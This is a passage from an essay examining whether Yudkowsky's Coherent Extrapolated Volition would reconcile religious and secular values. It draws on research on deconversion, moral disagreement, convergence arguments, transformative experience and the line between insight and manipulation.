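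The programmers and Yudkowsky can accept the same procedure because each side expects to be proved right. They can't both be right, and the extrapolation might not produce agreement on either view. Their bargain also depends on nobody seeing the result beforehand. If the programmers learned that everyone would become an atheist, they would have to choose between the procedure and their faith. Yudkowsky would face a similar choice if he learned that everyone would become a Muslim with al-Qaeda's morals.

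Research on deconversion gives neither side much support. More Americans leave religion than take it up, but mainly because more of them start out religious. At present rates, neither religious nor nonreligious Americans would disappear.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far an AI can rely on an extrapolation. **Spread** is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow for reasons nobody can foresee. **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you now, and how shaky the steps leading to it are.

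He didn't have religion in mind when he defined these, but researchers who follow people in and out of faith could estimate all three.

| Measure | A religious example | What researchers could record |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Two similar Baptists end up as an atheist and a pastor | How much outcomes vary among closely matched believers over many years |
| Muddle | A woman rejects the idea of hell and is afraid of going there | Contradictory answers in one interview, or repeated leaving and returning |
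| Distance | A believer can't imagine how anyone could be content without God | Whether believers agree with, or even understand, accounts by people who once believed as they do |

Spread is the easiest to estimate and to misread. Suppose 30 of 100 similar Baptists lose their faith within ten years. Each of them may have started with a 30% chance of losing it. Or 30 may have been certain to leave and 70 certain to stay, because of some difference the researchers hadn't measured. An AI with perfect information would find a lot of spread in the first case and none in the second. The Chinese Protestants who later left their religion already had somewhat different values from those who stayed, which suggests that better measurement would remove some of the apparent spread.

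Yudkowsky's example of muddle fits religion well. Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. A believer is muddled in the same way if she won't say what she would want if there were no God, but would be furious to learn that she had given up a career for nothing. So is an atheist who won't say what he would want if there were a God, but would bitterly regret having ignored God.

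Researchers would have to be careful not to treat every change of mind as confusion. Some of the American teenagers who left religion came back and then left again. They may have wanted religion only when they didn't have it, or they may have changed their minds because they moved or fell in love.

Researchers can't ask a woman's former self what she thinks of her present views, but they could show believers an account by someone who had left their church and ask whether they found it convincing, understandable but wrong, or baffling. Those answers correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's short, medium and long distances. Ten years later, the researchers could check whether the people who had been baffled were any less likely to have left.

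If spread and muddle were too high, Yudkowsky wants CEV's AI to leave the question pending, ask a programmer or shut down safely. He also wants the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. People could therefore keep disagreeing about God without defeating the whole proposal, as long as their extrapolated wishes agreed on other matters, for example that nobody should be killed for leaving a religion.

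### How the order of evidence could matter

Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that God exists, so their odds are 1 to 1. Both are about to see the same two pieces of evidence. One is three times as likely to turn up if God exists, and the other is three times as likely to turn up if he doesn't. Someone who gave both their full weight would multiply the odds by 3 for one and divide by 3 for the other, ending at 50% in either order.

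Now suppose that Ana and Ben both discount evidence against whatever they currently think, counting it as only 1.5 to 1. Ana sees the favourable evidence first, and Ben sees the unfavourable first.

| | Start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (favourable first) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Ben (unfavourable first) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 3 (25%) | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 1 to 2 (33%) |

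They started with the same opinion, saw the same evidence and reasoned by the same rule, but Ana now leans towards belief and Ben towards disbelief. More reading could widen the gap. Another balanced pair, in whatever order, would take Ana to 4 to 1 (80%) and Ben to 1 to 4 (20%). One-sided evidence could still tip Ana towards disbelief, because two further unfavourable pieces in a row would take her from 67% to 47%.

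The numbers are invented, but several findings suggest that people do something like this. Most of Altemeyer's strict believers kept their view of the Bible. Simpson's surest believers in an afterlife were the least impressed by arguments against it, and philosophers favoured arguments for their own view of God. An AI shifted people least on the conspiracy theories that mattered most to them.

Wood and Porter found no general backfire effect, which limits how strong the discounting could be. Their result is still compatible with the example, in which contrary evidence moves Ana and Ben in the right direction but not far enough. The experiment in which an AI argued for and against conspiracy theories with about equal success doesn't settle whether people discount contrary evidence either, because its participants started out unsure and so had no current view to protect.

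The order in which people encounter religious material can also have the opposite effect, if one former Latter-day Saint was right that early honesty from the church would have prevented a later departure. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of order by giving believers and doubters the same material in different orders and questioning them a year later.

Even when discounting is reasonable, a careful reasoner who had seen all the evidence would reconsider the first piece in light of the second. Better thinking should therefore remove much of the effect of order on beliefs. Values are harder, because no rule like the one for odds determines how far a love of tradition should give way to a love of freedom.

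### Disagreements that facts may not settle

Nobody can observe people reflecting under ideal conditions, so the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias start from disagreements that already exist. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, sets out their argument against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Many realists accept that deep moral disagreement would be rare among people who were rational, impartial and fully informed about non-moral facts. These realists attribute current disagreement to bias, poor reasoning or mistakes about non-moral facts, including religious ones. Doris and Plakias look for moral disagreements that none of these causes explain, because they think such disagreements would probably persist under ideal conditions.

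Doris and Plakias take one example from research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans. Southerners were more likely than Northerners to say that a man is "extremely justified" in answering an insult with violence. The research also compared employers' responses to two fictitious job applicants. One had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and the other had stolen a car when his family was desperate. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the first applicant, while Northern employers treated the two alike. Doris and Plakias argue that the groups don't disagree about what counts as an insult, that no religious difference explains the gap, and that being quick to fight hardly serves Southerners' interests.

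In another study, Chinese and American students read about a town where the authorities framed an innocent man for murder to prevent a riot that would have killed many people. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were really to blame for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers about how much suffering the punishment and the riot would cause, so disagreement about those facts doesn't explain their different verdicts.

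Critics have questioned how deep these disagreements go. Southerners may be more willing to forgive violence without thinking it more permissible. Both groups of students seemed to care about the innocent man and about peace, and may have differed only over how to weigh them. This doesn't help realists much if the weighing is itself a moral question. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a 2023 dissertation, rejects one attempt to explain disagreements away by appealing to shared values.

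Fitzpatrick's own reply is that people absorb most of their moral judgments from others and form them quickly, without much thought. Many realists think that moral inquiry means adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Probably few of the people in these surveys had done that. Their disagreement might come from a lack of reflection, which ideal conditions would correct. Fitzpatrick concludes that Doris and Plakias have more work to do, not that they are wrong.

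This reply is fair, but it could excuse almost any disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that descriptions of the method are too vague to make it easy to tell whether anyone has applied it competently. Brian Leiter therefore prefers to look at moral philosophers, who have reflected for years and still disagree about basic principles. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up on agreement among them, suggesting in 1984 that secular moral reasoning was still young and that religion had held back earlier inquiry. A believer could argue instead that secular philosophers have spent two centuries ignoring the most relevant fact, that God exists.

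If Parfit was right, we might expect people from different religions to agree more about morality after leaving them. Americans who leave a religion do tend to become more liberal, which looks like a small step in that direction. But they may be adopting the opinions of the secular people around them. Fitzpatrick notes that Doris and his colleagues wouldn't count such agreement, where one culture absorbs others, as a sign that people are approaching the truth.

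Religious disputes also threaten convergence less than the Southern and Chinese examples do. If one person opposes assisted dying because life belongs to God, and another supports it because there is no God, they disagree about a fact, and full information would settle it. Disagreements among people who already agree about God are more informative. Devout Christians disagree with each other about the death penalty, and so do atheists, so settling whether God exists would not be enough to settle that dispute.

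### How much agreement to expect

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether most people would eventually share an accurate view of what makes the future good and care enough to act on it. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle very powerful AI.

People who expect wide agreement have a reasonable case. Almost everyone already values health, prosperity and some control over their own life. Many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes, which better information would correct. Over the past few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and come to value democracy and the equality of women. Advanced AI could also let each person run billions of simulated courses of reflection, starting from different points and lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Research on deconversion adds some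 support, since the Belgian believers, deconverts and lifelong unbelievers all cared strongly about other people, and they would still have that in common whoever turned out to be wrong about God.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are not persuaded that reflection would bring people together. They argue that people agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, a person who valued only pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while one who valued getting what she wanted would find that life nearly worthless. Agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a revelation against it after years of pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the revelation convenient, while a believer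 may think that God gave it when the church needed it. In either case, Mormons did not come to agree with their neighbours by each thinking the question through.

They also compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place are still close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. If each takes n steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them is about √(2n) steps, which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If reflection works like this, people agree as much as they do because they have reflected very little.

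Whether the comparison works depends on how random reflection is. If good reasons lead people in the same direction, people who start far apart could come to agree. People's values do seem to shift in a consistent direction when they change religion, but that direction depends on the change. Deconverts in Belgium cared about tradition nearly as little as people who never had a religion. Converts' values change as well, perhaps towards those their new church teaches. Both groups could be responding to reasons, or they could be coming to resemble their new friends.

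The main argument against convergence is meant to apply whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, everyone might discover them and some people might still not care. A Christian version of this thought appears in the New Testament letter of James, which mentions demons who believe in God and shudder. If there are no moral facts, people with different starting points have no reason to end in the same place. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to choose the best of countless possible experiences, with no fact to settle the choice. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions.

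Many people may not want open-ended reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some to accept reflection only if certain starting beliefs, such as a religion, can't be questioned, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Buck Shlegeris predicts something similar for devout families with their own AI.

Their argument is strong against the hope that everyone will want the same ideal future, but less damaging to CEV. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements would lose much of that value. Yudkowsky wants to use people's extrapolated wishes to choose a small set of background rules, without settling the details of anyone's life. People could agree on those rules while disagreeing about much else.

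Moorhouse and MacAskill also see more hope in trade than in agreement. If most people wanted a familiar kind of future and a minority wanted something stranger, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other reachable galaxies. Believers and unbelievers could make a similar deal, provided that neither side's values required it to convert the other. Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers would reject such a deal because they want Islam to spread across the stars.

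### Does the later self know better?

Suppose reflection turned Hannah into an atheist, or Tom into a Christian. Each would probably say afterwards that they now saw things more clearly. Should the earlier Hannah and Tom trust that judgment?

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also changes what she values. Her best-known example is having a first child. In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Blanchard and Paul apply the idea to gaining and losing faith. They imagine a sceptic who is happy to read arguments for God's existence. A believer tells him that he must also pray and be ready to submit to God before he can recognize the evidence. The sceptic refuses because he fears that the practice would turn him into someone he now finds alien, and that it might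 do so even if God doesn't exist. A believer whom Tom invited to live for a year as if there were no God could refuse for the same reason.

Blanchard and Paul distinguish two ways of changing sides. A person may learn something new, as when someone from a secular family first hears the traditional arguments for God, and this gives her an advantage over her former self. Or she may come to see the same facts in a different light, and then she can't easily return to her old point of view to compare it fairly with the new one. In that case, they think she should treat her former self as she would an equally intelligent and well-informed person who disagrees with her. Philosophers disagree about whether one may stand firm in such a case or should become less confident, but on either view, having changed her mind doesn't by itself give her an advantage over her former self.

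Most real changes mix the two. Zach, the former Latter-day Saint, learned facts about Joseph Smith's marriages, and he plainly knows more about that subject than he once did. But he also left because he felt in the temple that he should, just as he had once felt that the Book of Mormon was true. If the earlier feeling was poor evidence, it is hard to see why the later one was better. Blanchard and Paul's conclusion therefore applies to parts of a person's new outlook, but not necessarily all of it.

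They also discuss a problem that Daniel Garber raises about Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers to act as if they believed, by going to Mass for example, and expected belief to follow. Garber points out that belief might follow even if God doesn't exist, and that the new believer couldn't tell the difference from the inside. Losing faith can work the same way. A man who stops praying, avoids church and spends his evenings with atheists may stop believing even if God does exist, and he will then find his disbelief quite reasonable. Garber advises the new believer to keep believing but continue reviewing the evidence, and to be very cautious about acting on the new belief when the stakes are high. This advice seems just as sensible for the new atheist.

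A change of outlook can sometimes be shown to be an improvement. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (Faulkner 2019) contrasts religious conversion with scientific revolutions. A new scientific theory can explain why the old one succeeded as far as it did, using standards that supporters of both accept. Stories about seeing the light instead describe the old self as badly wrong and explain what caused the error. Saint Paul could say that sin had blinded him when he persecuted Christians. A former believer who says only that her parents indoctrinated her tells the same kind of story.

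Either of them could do better by appealing to a standard that the earlier self also accepted. Deuteronomy says that if a prophet's prediction fails, the message did not come from God. Someone who leaves a church because its prophecy failed can point out that her believing self accepted that test. An atheist who becomes a Christian because he finds the historical evidence for the Gospels better than he had thought can say he always cared about such evidence. In each case the earlier self might still dispute the facts, but would have to admit that they mattered.

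This helps with beliefs more than with values. David Enoch's watch example also casts doubt on whether a later self could know better about value. If her attitudes make things good for her, there is nothing apart from them for her to be right about. Sobel's reply gives the later self some authority if she is better informed, but it doesn't help to choose between two selves who know the same facts and want different things. Enoch's later paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observes that philosophers who base norms on our responses rarely count all our actual responses. These philosophers still have to explain why the responses they privilege should count.

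Someone who believes in a standard outside herself can avoid this difficulty. A convert may say that God's will is such a standard and that she can now see it, and a deconvert who believes in moral facts may say that religion had hidden them. But each needs to show that the new view is accurate, which the earlier self denied.

### Insight or manipulation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the related question of how to tell moral insight from having one's mind hacked. He imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who has only heard about the novel regards it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had given her moral insight. Anyone defining idealized reflection has to decide whether the ideal version of her reads the book.

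One possible test is whether the method would have worked with any message. Suppose a teenager at a Baptist camp becomes a Baptist after a week of singing, little sleep and warm attention, and the same week at a Muslim camp would have made her a Muslim. That counts against treating her new faith as an insight. The test would also rule against an online forum that welcomed lonely people if it would have made them atheists, Catholics or vegans depending on who ran it.

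But the test rules out too much. Parents who make sacrifices for their beliefs seem to pass on their religion in much the same way whichever religion it is, and children of atheists also learn their outlook at home. People who love their home town would have loved another if they had grown up there, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also misses some manipulation. A message could be manipulative because of its content, for instance if it plays on a particular fear, and then no other message could replace it.

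When a method changes people's factual beliefs, we can at least check whether it tends to lead them to the truth. An AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to reject them, so being persuaded by it proves little, but the theories themselves are true or false. A subjectivist can't check changes in values this way. Asking the changed person whether she approves doesn't help either, because successful brainwashing would make her approve, and converts and deconverts can both be sincerely grateful for the change.

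If the earlier person chooses how she will reflect, she could choose badly. A believer or an atheist might rule out every source that could correct her. Asking how she would choose if she were ideally wise is circular, because the procedure was supposed to define what ideal wisdom leads to. Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Different procedures might lead to many of the same conclusions, and where they don't, he suggests treating one's imagined wiser selves as advisers. A person can learn that she would become an atheist under one procedure and a nun under another, and then she has to decide how much weight to give each of those selves.

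That option isn't open to Hannah, who can't manage her own affairs, and CEV wouldn't wait for each person to decide. Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to the result. He says that his own answer after such improvement would be the right one for him, but that CEV, which extrapolates everyone, "has no moral authority". If it disagreed with him, he would feel no duty to change his mind. He thinks the AI shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies.

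A devout woman could therefore keep her faith in a world that CEV had shaped, whatever the extrapolated humans believed about God. But she would have to live under the rules they had chosen, without having been told why they chose them.
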